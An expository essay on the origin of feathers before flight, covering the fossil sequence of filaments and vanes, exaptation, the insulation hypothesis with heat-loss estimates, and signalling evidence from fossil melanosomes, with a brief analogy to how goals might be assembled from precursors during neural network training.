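# Feathers before flight, and what their changes of function suggest about learned goals in neural networks

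## What a feather is, where feathers appear, and what a change of function means

Feathers are outgrowths of the skin that form the surface of a bird's wing. Among living animals, only birds have them. Fossils have shown that feathers evolved before flight and first served some other purpose, though until the 1990s most naturalists thought that feathers, birds and flight arose together. Many dinosaurs that could not fly had feathers or a coat of simpler hair-like strands, and some of them had no wings of any kind. Most researchers think that early feathers kept animals warm or served for display, though some argue for other uses, such as catching prey and covering eggs.

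In biology, a change of function occurs when a part that evolved for one use comes to serve another, and feathers are the standard textbook example. They are a good case to study because fossils preserve several of the intermediate forms, but a difficult one because fossils don't preserve how the animals used them.

### The parts of a feather

A modern feather grows out of a follicle, a pit in the skin that surrounds its base. It grows from the base, so the tip forms first and newer tissue pushes it outward. A stiff shaft, the rachis, runs along the middle. Barbs branch off both sides of the shaft, and smaller barbules branch off the barbs. Some barbules carry microscopic hooklets that catch on the neighbouring barb and fasten the row into a flat sheet, the vane. When a bird runs its bill along a ruffled feather, it refastens the hooklets. A feather with a central shaft and a flat surface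 of barbs on each side is called vaned, or pennaceous. Down has a rudimentary shaft, a tuft of barbs and no vane. The large flight feathers of a wing usually have a vane that is narrower on its leading side, and biologists associate this asymmetry with aerodynamic use.

Living birds use their feathers for much more than flight. *The origin and early evolution of feathers* (Xu and Barrett, 2025) also lists touch, signalling, insulation, waterproofing, nest building, brooding, camouflage and protection from parasites. Any of these could in principle have been the first function of feathers.

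Feathers are hard to define. In living birds, zoologists identify them by the follicles that produce them. Xu and Barrett point out that the wild turkey's "beard" does not count as feathers because its bristles, though they branch and contain the same type of protein, do not grow from follicles. Palaeontologists have yet to establish whether the simplest coverings on fossils grew from follicles, and Barrett, in an account by the Natural History Museum, allows that some dinosaur feathers may have lacked them. As a result, the word has taken on broader meanings. *Cellular structure of dinosaur scales reveals retention of reptile-type skin* distinguishes four uses of "feather" in the literature, ranging from only structures comparable to modern feathers to every hair-like or vaned outgrowth on a pterosaur, dinosaur or bird. "Filament" is a more neutral word for a thin, hair-like outgrowth of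 the skin, unbranched or simply branched, whatever its ancestry.

### The family tree

Filaments and feathers both occur within Avemetatarsalia, a large group of reptiles that includes pterosaurs, dinosaurs and birds but not crocodiles. The group dates back about 245 million years, to early in the Triassic period. The three main branches of dinosaurs are the ornithischians, the long-necked sauropodomorphs, and the theropods, which were mostly two-legged meat-eaters. Birds are a late offshoot of the theropods and belong to a smaller theropod group, the pennaraptorans, in which vaned feathers occur.

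| Group | What they were | Age | Outgrowths on known fossils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pterosaurs | Flying reptiles with wings of skin | Triassic to the end of the Cretaceous, 66 million years ago | Filaments, some apparently branched |
| Ornithischians | Plant-eaters such as *Triceratops* and the duck-bills | Same end date; the known filaments are Jurassic and Cretaceous | Filaments in three genera |
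| Theropods outside the pennaraptorans | *Sinosauropteryx*, the tyrannosaurs and many others | Triassic onwards; the known filaments are Jurassic and Cretaceous | Filaments, unbranched or branched |
| Pennaraptorans | *Caudipteryx*, *Microraptor*, *Anchiornis*, birds | Common ancestor about 185 million years ago | Vaned feathers |
| Birds | *Archaeopteryx* and all living birds | From about 150 million years ago | Vaned feathers, many with asymmetric vanes |

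The figure of 185 million years comes from *Estimating Ancestral States of Complex Characters*, in which Cockx, Benton and Keating (2025) statistically inferred the coverings of extinct ancestors from the shape of the evolutionary tree and the coverings of 94 kinds of dinosaur and pterosaur. The oldest vaned feathers found so far are about 160 million years old.

Nobody knows what covered the earliest theropods or the earliest sauropodomorphs, because rocks of the right age that preserve skin are scarce. Even a well-preserved fossil without filaments doesn't prove that the animal had none. Palaeontologists have hundreds of well-preserved skeletons of *Psittacosaurus*, a small relative of *Triceratops*, and only one has filaments. Because of these gaps, researchers dispute whether the filaments of pterosaurs and dinosaurs go back to one ancestor about 245 million years ago or arose separately.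 If they arose separately, Cockx and colleagues estimate that the line leading to bird feathers began between 212 and 190 million years ago.

### *Sinosauropteryx*

For more than a century, the oldest known animal with feathers was *Archaeopteryx*, found in a Bavarian quarry in 1861. Its skeleton has many reptilian features, but naturalists were so sure that only birds had feathers that, according to Xu and Barrett, the feather impressions around its bones were enough to establish it as the earliest known bird. In the 1970s the American palaeontologist John Ostrom revived an older theory that birds descend from theropod dinosaurs. He argued from skeletons; no feathered dinosaur was known at the time.

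In 1996 a Chinese farmer, Yumin Li, found the skeleton of a chicken-sized theropod in rock full of volcanic ash. Some weeks later the Canadian palaeontologist Phil Currie, who was leading a tour group, noticed it in the back room of a Beijing museum. A fringe of thin strands ran along its back from the top of the head to the tip of the tail, and some seemed to branch at the base. That October, Currie and his colleague Pei-ji Chen took photographs to a conference in New York, where Ostrom had to sit down when he saw them. Chinese scientists named the animal *Sinosauropteryx* before the end of the year. This account comes from Brusatte's *'He began to cry, and almost fell to the floor'*, an excerpt from his 2026 book on the history of birds.

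The animal had no wings and closely resembled *Compsognathus*, a small running theropod known from Germany. If its strands were feathers, then an animal could have feathers without being a bird or being able to fly. Some researchers doubted that the strands were feathers, since they could have been shreds of rotting skin or a product of fossilisation.

Later discoveries removed most of that doubt. *Caudipteryx*, a turkey-sized theropod, had feathers with a shaft, barbs and vanes, and so did the crow-sized *Microraptor*. Brusatte counts the simpler strands as feathers because they are hollow, chemical tests find feather-like proteins in them, and they contain melanosomes, the tiny pigment bodies that colour living feathers. He also cites a young theropod's tail in amber from Myanmar, announced in 2016, on which the feathers have barbs and barbules and can be seen growing from follicles. Xu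 and Barrett are more guarded about several of these points. Geochemical tests have yet to confirm the melanosomes reported in theropods, other researchers have questioned whether the protein tests work on material so old, and the place of the amber specimen in the family tree is uncertain. These reservations matter for the filaments on distant relatives of birds, but not for *Caudipteryx*, whose feathers have a clearly visible shaft and barbs. In the Natural History Museum's account, Barrett says that everyone agrees about the feathers of the close relatives of birds, "but there's little consensus beyond that."

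### The order of forms

Older fossils do not always have simpler feathers. *Sinosauropteryx* lived about 125 million years ago, some 25 million years after *Archaeopteryx*, but its covering was much simpler. Researchers therefore use the family tree to infer the order in which feather types evolved. If the theropod lines that branched off early have only filaments and later ones have vanes, the vane most likely arose in between. On this reading, the ancestors of *Sinosauropteryx* split from the ancestors of birds before vaned feathers existed, and their descendants kept the older kind of covering.

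Xu and Barrett arrange the theropod evidence in four stages. Unbranched filaments come first, and the earliest-branching theropod with them is *Sciurumimus*, whose filaments form a crest along the tail. Next come branched filaments, either in tufts that spread from a common base or with side-branches along a central strand. They appear on early coelurosaurs (the theropod subgroup that includes tyrannosaurs and birds) such as *Sinosauropteryx* and *Dilong*. Feathers with symmetric vanes appear at the base of the pennaraptorans, and *Anchiornis* had them on its wings. Asymmetric vanes appear slightly higher on the tree, at the base of the paravians, the pennaraptoran subgroup made up of birds and their nearest relatives. *Microraptor* had asymmetric feathers on its feet. Asymmetric vanes, which biologists connect with flight, are therefore older than birds, and the other three stages are older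 still.

Some animals fit this sequence less neatly. *Yutyrannus*, a large tyrannosaur relative, and *Beipiaosaurus* had broad, unbranched filaments, although both belong to lines that split off after branching had appeared. Xu and Barrett interpret these filaments as specialised ornaments, not survivals of the earliest stage. *Ornithomimus*, an ostrich-like theropod outside the pennaraptorans, once seemed to be an exception to the rule about vanes because one specimen bore what looked like quill knobs, the bumps where wing feathers anchor to bone. Cockx and colleagues follow a later reading in which its plumage consisted of broad filaments. They also leave open whether asymmetric vanes evolved once or twice. Birds had them, as did the dromaeosaurs, the "raptor" family that includes *Microraptor*, but no fossil that Cockx and colleagues count as a troodontid, another family of close bird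 relatives, preserves the forelimb feathers. Without that evidence, one origin and two origins fit about equally well.

### Mivart's objection and Darwin's reply

The fossil sequence bears on an objection nearly as old as the theory of natural selection. It came from St George Mivart, an English biologist who first accepted natural selection and later grew hostile to it, according to St John's College, Cambridge's *'On the Genesis of Species', by St George Jackson Mivart (1871)*. Natural selection preserves a variation only if it helps the animal that has it. Mivart granted that this could improve an organ that was already useful, but he denied that it could start a new one, because the first trace of the organ would be too slight to help. People now usually put the objection as the question "What use is half a wing?" Mivart himself thought a bird's wing must have come about through a "comparatively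 sudden modification of a marked and important kind".

Darwin replied in a chapter he added to a late edition of *Origin of Species*. He argued that a small amount of a useful trait is often useful. In a drought, an ancestor of the giraffe that could reach an inch or two higher than its neighbours would find leaves when they found none. He also argued that a structure may do one job while it is small or simple and a different job once it has grown. He illustrated this with the comb of horny plates, or lamellae, inside the bills of ducks and geese. The common goose has about 27 coarse plates on each side of the upper bill, ending in tooth-like knobs, and tears grass with them. The Egyptian goose has a bill much like a duck's and also feeds mainly on grass, though it squirts water out at the corners as a duck does. The common duck has about 50 plates on each side and regularly sifts mud through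 them. In the shoveller, a duck that feeds almost entirely by sifting, Darwin counted 188 thin, elastic plates on a side. These living species show a series of forms between a bill suited to tearing grass and one suited to sifting, and each form is useful to the bird that has it.

Darwin used the series to show how the baleen of whales, the great sieve in their mouths, might have begun as rough points on the palate. He claimed only that it was not incredible that the ancestors of whales had mouths like a duck's. That answers Mivart, who had said that no useful beginning was possible, but it does not establish which beginning occurred. Darwin's best-known case of changed function shows the difference between a possible history and the actual one. He thought that the swim-bladder of fishes had turned into lungs, but biologists now think that lungs turned into the swim-bladder. He also argued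 from embryos that the bird's wing evolved gradually. The wings of birds and bats and the legs of horses look the same at an early stage and diverge by fine steps, which would be strange if wings had appeared all at once.

### Adaptation, exaptation and secondary adaptation

Darwin described changes of function but did not name the features they produce. Later biologists spoke of "preadaptation" and then had to explain that they did not mean evolution plans ahead. Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, saw a deeper problem, which was that biologists used "adaptation" both for any feature that helps its owner now and for a feature that natural selection built for its present job. They took an example from Darwin, the unfused skull bones of young mammals, which help the head through the birth canal and may be indispensable there. Young birds and reptiles also have unfused skulls, though they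 only have to break out of an egg, so helping with birth is not the reason the open joints exist.

Gould and Vrba reserved "adaptation" for a feature that natural selection shaped for its current role. They called a feature an exaptation if it is useful in a role that selection did not originally shape it for, and they called its recruitment into that role co-option. Before co-option, the feature may have been an adaptation for something else, or it may have had no use at all, like the skull joints, which Darwin attributed to the laws of growth. A co-opted feature seldom suits its new role perfectly, so selection modifies it further, and those modifications are secondary adaptations. For example, the order of bones in a land animal's leg is an exaptation for walking because land animals inherited it from fishes, while many details of the leg's shape and muscles are secondary adaptations to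 life on land.

Feathers were their first extended example. They took a scenario that was current at the time, much of it Ostrom's, and said plainly that they were not vouching for it:

1. Selection produces the basic feather because it keeps the animal warm. The feather is an adaptation for insulation.
2. The animal begins to trap insects with its feathered arms. For that purpose the basic feather is an exaptation.
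3. Selection enlarges the feathers and arranges them along the arm, which makes a better trap. Their size and arrangement are adaptations for catching insects.
4. The animal takes to the air, and the large arm feathers become exaptations for flight. Selection then refines feathers, skeleton and nerves for flying, and these refinements are secondary adaptations.
5. The black heron of Africa spreads its wings over shallow water like an umbrella and fishes in the shade. The wing is an exaptation for shading, and the inherited behaviour of spreading it is an adaptation for fishing.

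Under this scheme, whether a feather is an adaptation depends on which part and which use we mean. In the scenario, the same barbs are an adaptation for warmth and an exaptation for flight. If selection for flight then produced an asymmetric vane, the vane would be an adaptation for flight.

Gould and Vrba also wrote that finding a "small running dinosaur, ancestral to birds and clothed with feathers" would settle whether early feathers were exaptations for flight. *Sinosauropteryx*, found fourteen years later, does not fit this description exactly, because it is younger than *Archaeopteryx* and so cannot be its ancestor. But its place in the family tree, together with those of the other filamented theropods, shows that feathers in their basic form are older than flight, so selection for flight cannot have started them. The fossils do not establish the rest of the proposed sequence of functions.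 A fringe of strands on a running dinosaur is what one would expect if the first feathers were for warmth, but also if they were for display, and later critics have doubted how often anyone can recover such a sequence at all.

### The question for neural networks

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, which usually start out random. In training, a scoring rule rates the network's output, then gradient descent, the standard training procedure, calculates which small change to each weight would improve the score and makes those changes. These steps repeat, often millions of times. Engineers can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at any moment. A series of checkpoints resembles a fossil record, except that each saved network can still be run. Some researchers expect that training can give a network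 a learned goal, meaning an outcome that its behaviour is organised to bring about, as distinct from the score it was trained on. For example, a network that learns to solve mazes whose exits are always green may have learned to look for exits or to look for green. Gradient descent makes changes that improve the score now, regardless of whether they might be useful later. The same limit in natural selection led Mivart to ask how a wing could begin. A learned goal may therefore have precursors, components that did some other job earlier in training and then became part of what pursues the goal.

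## The case that the first feathers kept animals warm

Mivart's objection, applied to feathers, is that the first few filaments on bare skin would have been useless. The most common reply is that they kept the animal warm. A coat of filaments holds a layer of still air against the skin, as fur does, and the down of living birds works mainly as insulation. Gould and Vrba's scenario also began with insulation. But a coat produces no heat, so it is most useful to an animal that generates plenty of its own. This explanation therefore assumes that the first feathered animals did so.

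### Feathers and faster lives in the Triassic

Benton, Dhouailly and colleagues (*The early origin of feathers*, 2019) link the first filaments to a period when land animals were becoming more active. They accept the filaments of pterosaurs as feathers, which puts the origin of feathers about 250 million years ago, in the Early Triassic. Life was then recovering from the largest mass extinction on record, which had wiped out more than 90% of species at the end of the Permian. During the recovery, both the archosaurs (the group that includes crocodiles, pterosaurs, dinosaurs and birds) and the synapsids (the line that led to mammals) became more active.

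Several kinds of evidence point to the change. Fossil trackways from around the world shift from a sprawling to an upright gait at about the time of the extinction. An upright animal can breathe while it runs, which a sprawling lizard cannot do. The bones of Triassic archosaurs and synapsids have narrow canals and small cell spaces, from which palaeontologists infer small red blood cells and a high capacity for using oxygen. The texture of archosaur bone is also closer to a bird's than a crocodile's, a sign of fast growth. Dinosaurs, pterosaurs and their ancestors had air spaces in their skeletons, which suggests that they had air sacs and a one-way flow of air through the lungs, as birds do.

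From this Benton and colleagues conclude that the ancestors of dinosaurs and pterosaurs were endotherms, animals that keep warm by burning food quickly rather than taking most of their heat from their surroundings, as lizards and crocodiles do. Large animals lose heat slowly because they have little skin for their volume. Animals less than about two metres long could not rely on their bulk, so they probably needed an insulating covering. The synapsids acquired hair under the same pressures. On this view, feathers "presumably evolved initially to provide insulation", and display and flight came later. Giant dinosaurs may have lost their coats as they evolved larger bodies, much as elephants have lost most of their hair.

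This explains why a coat would have helped small Triassic animals, but it is not evidence that they had one. The oldest fossils with filaments are tens of millions of years younger than these animals. If filaments arose separately in several groups, as some researchers believe, their origin would no longer coincide with the Triassic recovery, though the point about small, active bodies would still apply to each group. Benton and colleagues themselves list the initial function of feathers among their open questions.

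### How much heat a coat saves

A short calculation shows what a coat does. Heat leaving the body has to pass through the coat and then escape from its outer surface into the air. Each step resists the flow, and the two resistances add:

heat loss = area × temperature difference ÷ (coat thickness ÷ conductivity + 1 ÷ surface coefficient)

Suppose an animal has 0.1 m² of skin, roughly that of a 1 kg animal, and its skin is 15 K (15 °C) warmer than the air. Suppose also that its coat has a conductivity of 0.04 W/mK. Still air conducts at about 0.026 W/mK, and a real coat conducts somewhat more because heat also travels along the fibres and radiates between them. Finally, suppose the surface coefficient, the rate at which each square metre of surface sheds heat per degree, is 10 W/m²K. Thermal radiation supplies about 6 of that at these temperatures, and gently moving air can supply the rest.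 The conductivity and surface coefficient are round numbers for illustration, not measurements from a fossil coat.

Without a coat, the animal loses 0.1 × 15 ÷ 0.1 = 15 W. A 2 mm coat adds a resistance of 0.05 and cuts the loss to 10 W, and a 10 mm coat cuts it to about 4.3 W. The first two millimetres save 5 W and the next eight save only 5.7 W more, so even a very short coat saves a useful amount of heat if it traps air properly.

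The calculation treats the coat as a continuous layer, so it leaves out gaps between sparse filaments. It also leaves out wind that blows through the coat, sunshine that can warm the animal, and rain, which replaces trapped air with water that conducts heat more than twenty times better.

Whether the saving matters depends on how much heat the animal makes. Lovelace, Hartman and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Dragons*, estimated metabolic rates for a dinosaur of 15 to 60 kg from formulas fitted to living animals. A rough extrapolation of their figures to 1 kg gives about 0.6 W for a moderately active animal with a lizard-like metabolism and about 5 W for one with a metabolism like an ostrich's or emu's. The table applies those rates to the same three coats. Its last column assumes the body stores heat about as well as ordinary animal tissue, 3,500 joules per kilogram per degree.

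| Coat | Heat lost at a 15 K difference | Warmth above the air that 0.6 W maintains | Warmth above the air that 5 W maintains | Time to close about two-thirds of a gap with the surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 W | 0.6 K | 5 K | 1 hour |
| 2 mm | 10 W | 0.9 K | 7.5 K | 1½ hours |
| 10 mm | 4.3 W | 2.1 K | 17.5 K | 3½ hours |

These figures support a common objection to the insulation view, that a coat does little for an animal with a low metabolic rate. An animal with a lizard's metabolism stays only a degree and a half warmer with a 10 mm coat than with bare skin, and it takes more than three times as long to warm up in the morning. The coat slows cooling in the evening just as much, which is some benefit, but natural selection would have favoured it little, if at all. With an ostrich's metabolism, the same coat lets the animal stay 17 degrees warmer than the air instead of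 5. The insulation view is therefore most plausible if metabolic rates rose before filaments appeared, or at the same time. Benton and colleagues think the two changes happened together.

### A model of *Coelophysis*

Lovelace and colleagues ran a much fuller version of this calculation. For each hour, their program balances the heat an animal makes and absorbs from the sun against the heat it loses through breath, radiation and moving air. They applied it to *Coelophysis*, a slender theropod about 2.6 m long from the Late Triassic, and gave it a mass of 21 kg. To check the program, they also modelled the Komodo dragon and compared the output with field observations.

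They tried three climates, with air temperatures of 16–30 °C, 20–34 °C and 26–40 °C. The resting metabolic rate could be that of a lizard (3.4 W), an egg-laying mammal such as the platypus (about 12 W) or an ostrich-like bird (about 22 W). The body temperature could stay within 36–40 °C or fall as low as 32 °C or 26 °C. They ran each of the 27 combinations with bare skin, with a coat on the upper half of the body and with a full coat. The coat was 10 mm deep, with 2,000 filaments per square centimetre. The animal could fluff it up, pant, curl up, look for shade or get out of the wind. They counted a combination as viable if the animal kept its temperature within bounds without burning far more energy than ordinary activity requires.

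Three of the 27 combinations were viable with bare skin, 6 with half a coat and 10 with a full coat. In still air without sun, a bare animal with an ostrich-like metabolism was comfortable between 30 and 36 °C, and a fully coated one between 12 and 30 °C. In the cold climate, the bare animal needed more than twice its expected food, and the coated one slightly less than expected. The model also included *Plateosaurus*, an 850 kg long-necked plant-eater, which had 10 viable combinations with no coat. This fits Benton and colleagues' claim that large animals can do without insulation.

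A lizard-like metabolism did better than the table above might suggest. In the hot climate, a fully coated *Coelophysis* with a lizard's metabolism was viable as long as its body temperature could vary widely, while a bare one was slightly too cold in winter. No version with a lizard's metabolism was viable in the two cooler climates. A coat did no obvious harm to a low-energy animal in a hot place, but living in colder places required both a coat and a high metabolic rate.

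The geography of the fossils strengthens the case. One species of *Coelophysis* lived in the hot tropics of what is now the south-western United States. A similar species of about the same size lived in what is now Zimbabwe, then a temperate region with cold winters. No single metabolic rate and body temperature range worked in both climates, but a coat that varied in depth and coverage did. Living birds vary their plumage in this way, and can grow it denser when they adapt to cold.

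The model's climates may even have been too warm. *Global latitudinal gradients and the evolution of body size* (2024) reports simulated Triassic temperatures with annual averages of 3–10 °C at middle to high latitudes, well below the model's cold setting. However, that simulation tends to be colder than geological evidence indicates at high latitudes, so the true figure may lie in between.

The result depends on what *Coelophysis* could do to avoid the cold, and Lovelace and colleagues acknowledge a gap in their model here. Small animals that probably had no coats lived in the same temperate regions, including early turtles, slender relatives of crocodiles and the small plant-eating dinosaur *Thecodontosaurus*. The model would probably show that they were too cold in winter, so they must have burrowed or hibernated. Lovelace and colleagues did not allow for burrowing in an adult *Coelophysis*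 because they judged it unlikely. If they were wrong, it would have needed a coat much less. Nobody has found *Coelophysis* skin, so there is nothing to check the result against. Xu and Barrett cite the result only as a sign that *Coelophysis* might have needed filaments.

### How warm the animals were

The strength of the insulation view depends on the metabolism of early dinosaurs and their ancestors, but the best direct measurements come from animals that lived much later. Flores, Eagle and colleagues (2026), in *The body temperature of Tyrannosaurus rex*, estimated body temperature from tooth enamel. Heavy atoms of carbon and oxygen bond to each other more often in minerals that form at lower temperatures, so the proportion of these bonds shows how warm the body was when the tooth grew. Three teeth from two *T. rex* individuals averaged 36.3 °C, close to an elephant's body temperature.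 Five crocodile teeth from the same rock formation averaged 30.9 °C, although one gave 38.2 °C. Freshwater mussel shells from the same formation gave about 26 °C for the water in the warm season.

So *T. rex* was warmer than its surroundings and probably warmer than the crocodiles, though the margins of error are wide. But a multi-tonne animal can stay warm because of its size even with a slow metabolism, and Flores and colleagues caution against reading a metabolic rate from temperature alone. A smaller dinosaur is a better guide to metabolism. Lovelace and colleagues cite eggshell measurements that put the body temperature of oviraptorosaur mothers at about 32 °C. These feathered theropods weighed about as much as *Coelophysis*. They were cooler than an ostrich but warmer than one would expect of a 20 kg lizard at the high latitude where the eggs were laid.

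Both measurements come from the Cretaceous, at least 100 million years after the Early Triassic. Researchers still disagree on the wider question. Flores and colleagues summarise evidence from anatomy, growth, energy models and geography for endothermy in at least some dinosaurs. They also cite studies of fossil molecules and of the climates where different groups lived, which suggest that other dinosaurs had slower metabolisms. For the first animals with filaments, the evidence is still the indirect kind that Benton and colleagues assembled from tracks and bones.

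### *Yutyrannus* and the cold

The most striking fossil evidence for a warm coat comes from a large animal, where the theory would not lead one to expect it. In *A gigantic feathered dinosaur from the Lower Cretaceous of China*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2012) described three skeletons of *Yutyrannus*, a tyrannosaur relative that lived about 125 million years ago. They estimated that the largest weighed about 1,400 kg, some forty times as much as the largest dinosaur previously found with feathers. The largest one's tail had filaments at least 15 cm long. On one of the smaller skeletons, the filaments were more than 20 cm long on the neck and at least 16 cm long on what is probably the upper arm. The third had filaments near the hips and foot. Because the filaments were found on so many parts of the body, Xu and colleagues inferred that they covered much of it.

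A coat like that on such a large animal needs explaining, because large mammals in warm places tend to lose their hair. Xu and colleagues suggest a cold climate as one possible explanation, citing an estimate that the region averaged about 10 °C over the year, compared with about 18 °C at a similar latitude later in the Cretaceous. *Yutyrannus* would then resemble the bison, which is large but keeps its fur because it lives in the cold. *Rise of the king* (2025), a study of body size in tyrannosaurs and their relatives, also places the animal in a cool upland environment and treats it as an outlier in its group.

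This argument has weak points. The 10 °C figure comes from oxygen isotopes that Romain Amiot and colleagues measured in East Asian dinosaurs. In *Chilly times for Chinese dinosaurs* (2011), Amiot says that feathers would have given these animals an advantage over scaly ones, but that the results "do not prove in any way that feathers appeared because of their insulating characteristics". The link between the fossils and that climate also depends on where the fossils were found. The Australian Museum's *Yutyrannus huali* says that they came from a dealer and were "reportedly" found in Liaoning. Xu and colleagues also concede that the filaments are patchy on all three skeletons. If the filaments grew only on parts of the body, their main use may have been display, and Xu and Barrett later interpreted them as ornaments.

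*Yutyrannus* is good evidence that filaments could keep a dinosaur warm, and that selection sometimes favoured them for it. But it lived long after the first filaments appeared, so even a full winter coat would have little bearing on why they first evolved.

### Feathers as heat shields

A coat slows heat in both directions, so it can also keep an animal cool. The biologist Philip Regal built a theory on this in *The Evolutionary Origin of Feathers* (1975). He noticed that in several groups of living lizards the scales are longer in warm climates, and he reported experiments suggesting that long scales shade the body from the sun. He proposed that feathers began as such scales. As the scales grew longer they would have stiffened the skin, so they split into fine branches that let the animal bend. Muscles at their base could lift them to let the sun in on a cool morning and lower them at midday.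 On this theory the first animals with feathers didn't need a high metabolism. Warm-bloodedness came later, probably along with flight, when the animals were already insulated.

Regal's theory avoids the objection about slow warming, because an animal that can open its coat can still bask. But he thought the first feathers might have been vaned, whereas theropod fossils indicate that filaments came first. He also lacked the evidence now available for high metabolic rates long before flight. Benton and colleagues consider it too simple to say that feathers evolved from reptile scales, since some scales on birds' feet seem to be modified feathers.

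The physical principle still holds, as the *Coelophysis* model illustrates. With a full coat and an ostrich-like metabolism, the simulated animal overheated during the summer in the hot climate. The simulation included sunlight, so any shade the coat gave did not make up for the body heat it trapped. Shading is a more likely benefit for an animal that makes little heat of its own, and in that case it would have come before the rise in metabolism.

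### A sparse first coat

All the calculations so far assume a dense growth of filaments, but the first filaments were presumably sparse. Lovelace and colleagues estimate that a coat needs at least 800 to 1,000 hairs per square centimetre to reduce heat loss substantially. A skin with one filament in place of each scale would have only about 100 per square centimetre, even if the scales were just a millimetre across. This low density is a harder problem for the insulation view than the shortness of the coat, because a short coat saves a useful amount of heat only if it is dense enough to hold still air.

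Branching would help a coat insulate by adding strands. A down feather of a living bird has about 10 to 30 barbs, so 100 simple down-like tufts would put 1,000 to 3,000 strands on a square centimetre of skin, though barbs are not quite equivalent to hairs. But unbranched filaments come before branched ones in the theropod sequence, so branching explains how a coat became effective but does not explain how it began.

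Defenders of insulation could reply that selection can act on very small energy savings, and that scattered filaments might have helped a little in the coldest hours, especially in small young animals. Lovelace and colleagues did not test this directly, because they did not run their model with sparse coats or with young *Coelophysis*. Filaments may instead have first spread for a reason that did not depend on density. In living birds, thin feathers called filoplumes sense touch and bristles protect the eyes and face, and both can work in small numbers, as can a visible crest. If filaments became common for a reason like that, warmth would have been a by-product until the coat was dense enough to hold air, and selection for warmth could then have thickened it further. In Gould and Vrba's terms, the single filament would be an exaptation for insulation, and the dense coat an adaptation for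 it.

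## The case that feathers were signals from early on

Display is a possible use for the sparse first filaments, which the insulation view has trouble explaining, because a row of filaments can be visible without trapping air. In biology, a signal is a feature that evolved because of how other animals respond to it, for instance when a mate finds it attractive or a rival backs away. Sexual selection, Darwin's name for selection through success in mating, can favour a feature that does nothing else for its owner, such as the peacock's train. The ornithologist Richard Prum, a leading advocate of that theory, argues in Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2025) that feathers first emerged for insulation, camouflage and display.

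The bolder version of the signalling view is that filaments first evolved for display. The more modest version is that filaments began as a coat and some then evolved into vaned feathers for display. The fossil evidence on both versions consists of the feathers' shape, position and traces of colour.

### Ornaments on animals without wings

The tail crest of *Sciurumimus* would have added little warmth, and Xu and Barrett think it may show that signalling appeared early in the evolution of theropod feathers. They also allow that the plain filaments of such animals could have served for insulation, camouflage, display or several of these at once. The only known skeleton is of a very young animal, so the crest was probably not for courtship, at least at that age.

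*Beipiaosaurus* grew fine filaments alongside its broad, ribbon-like ones. Several fine strands trap more air than one broad strand made from the same amount of material, so warmth does not explain the broad ones well, which supports Xu and Barrett's interpretation of them as ornaments. *Beipiaosaurus* shows that display could shape an unbranched filament, but it lived in the Cretaceous, long after the first filaments.

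In 2012 Darla Zelenitsky and colleagues described skeletons of young and adult *Ornithomimus* from Alberta. The animals had filaments throughout life, but only an adult had marks on its forearm bones that looked like the attachments of large feathers. Features that appear at maturity, such as antlers, are often related to reproduction, so Zelenitsky's team linked these wing-like feathers to reproductive behaviour. That could mean courtship or covering eggs, which only adults do. The sample is small, and a young animal's feathers may have left no marks. Cockx and colleagues accept that the adults had broad filaments on their arms rather than vaned feathers. If so, the filaments could still have been an adults-only ornament, but they would not have formed an early wing.

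### How researchers read colour from fossils

Birds get most of their blacks, greys and browns from melanin. Cells pack this pigment into melanosomes, which are mostly between half a micrometre and two micrometres long, and pass them into the growing feather. There are two main kinds of melanin. Eumelanin gives black and dark brown, and phaeomelanin gives rusty and yellowish browns. In living birds, melanosomes rich in eumelanin tend to be rods, and those rich in phaeomelanin tend to be rounder. Because many fossil feathers preserve these bodies, researchers can estimate colour from their shape:

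1. They take small samples from several parts of the fossil and from the rock beside it, and examine them under a scanning electron microscope. If the tiny bodies occur in the feathers but not in the rock, they probably belonged to the animal.
2. They measure the length and width of many of these bodies.
3. They compare the measurements with those of melanosomes from living birds of known colour. A statistical program assigns each sample to the colour it most resembles.
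4. They map the results across the body to look for bands, spots or a dark back. An area without melanosomes was probably white, unless decay removed them.

Iridescence, the changing gloss of a starling or a hummingbird, depends on the arrangement of melanosomes as well as their shape. They lie in regular stacks within the feather, and reflections from successive layers reinforce some colours and cancel others, depending on the viewing angle. In living birds these melanosomes may be solid or hollow, and cylindrical or flattened. According to *Unambiguous evidence of brilliant iridescent feather color from hollow melanosomes*, the flat and hollow forms occur only in iridescent feathers. A fossil with flat melanosomes is therefore better evidence of iridescent colour than one with ordinary rods.

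The method can miss some colours. Melanin is unusually durable, but carotenoids, the pigments that make canaries yellow, rarely survive, so feathers that look white in a reconstruction may have been yellow. Prum adds that birds see ultraviolet light, so we cannot see some of the colours that matter to them.

Heat and pressure during burial can also shrink melanosomes and push them closer together. If they shrink equally in every direction, their ratio of length to width stays the same, but a method that uses absolute size will still give the wrong answer. In *Iridescent structural coloration in a crested Cretaceous enantiornithine bird*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) cut thin slices through a crest feather from an extinct enantiornithine bird about 120 million years old and calculated how light would reflect from the packed melanosomes inside. The feather would have looked dark when light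 struck it at up to 30 degrees, and its reflection would have shifted from red to deep blue between 40 and 70 degrees. They found similar colours when they allowed for shrinkage and changed spacing. Using only the ratio of length to width, they would have classified the crest as black or close to iridescent. Most studies of fossil colour examine only surfaces, which don't show how the melanosomes are arranged in depth.

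Chemical evidence can provide an independent check on whether structures in fossil feathers are melanosomes. *Melanin Concentration Gradients in Modern and Fossil Feathers* (Field, D'Alba and colleagues, 2013) examines a feather about 55 million years old from Denmark that fades from a dark tip to a lighter base. Electron microscopy and a map of trace metals showed that the fading came from differing amounts of melanin. Copper and sulphur are associated with dark melanins, while zinc together with sulphur can indicate phaeomelanin. Xu and Barrett object that nobody has yet presented such chemical evidence to confirm the melanosomes reported in theropods.

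### Bands, spangles and gloss

In 2010 Fucheng Zhang and colleagues reported rounded melanosomes in the dark bands on the tail of *Sinosauropteryx* and concluded that the bands were chestnut to reddish-brown. The pale bands between them may have been white. This was the first good evidence that a filament coat could be patterned.

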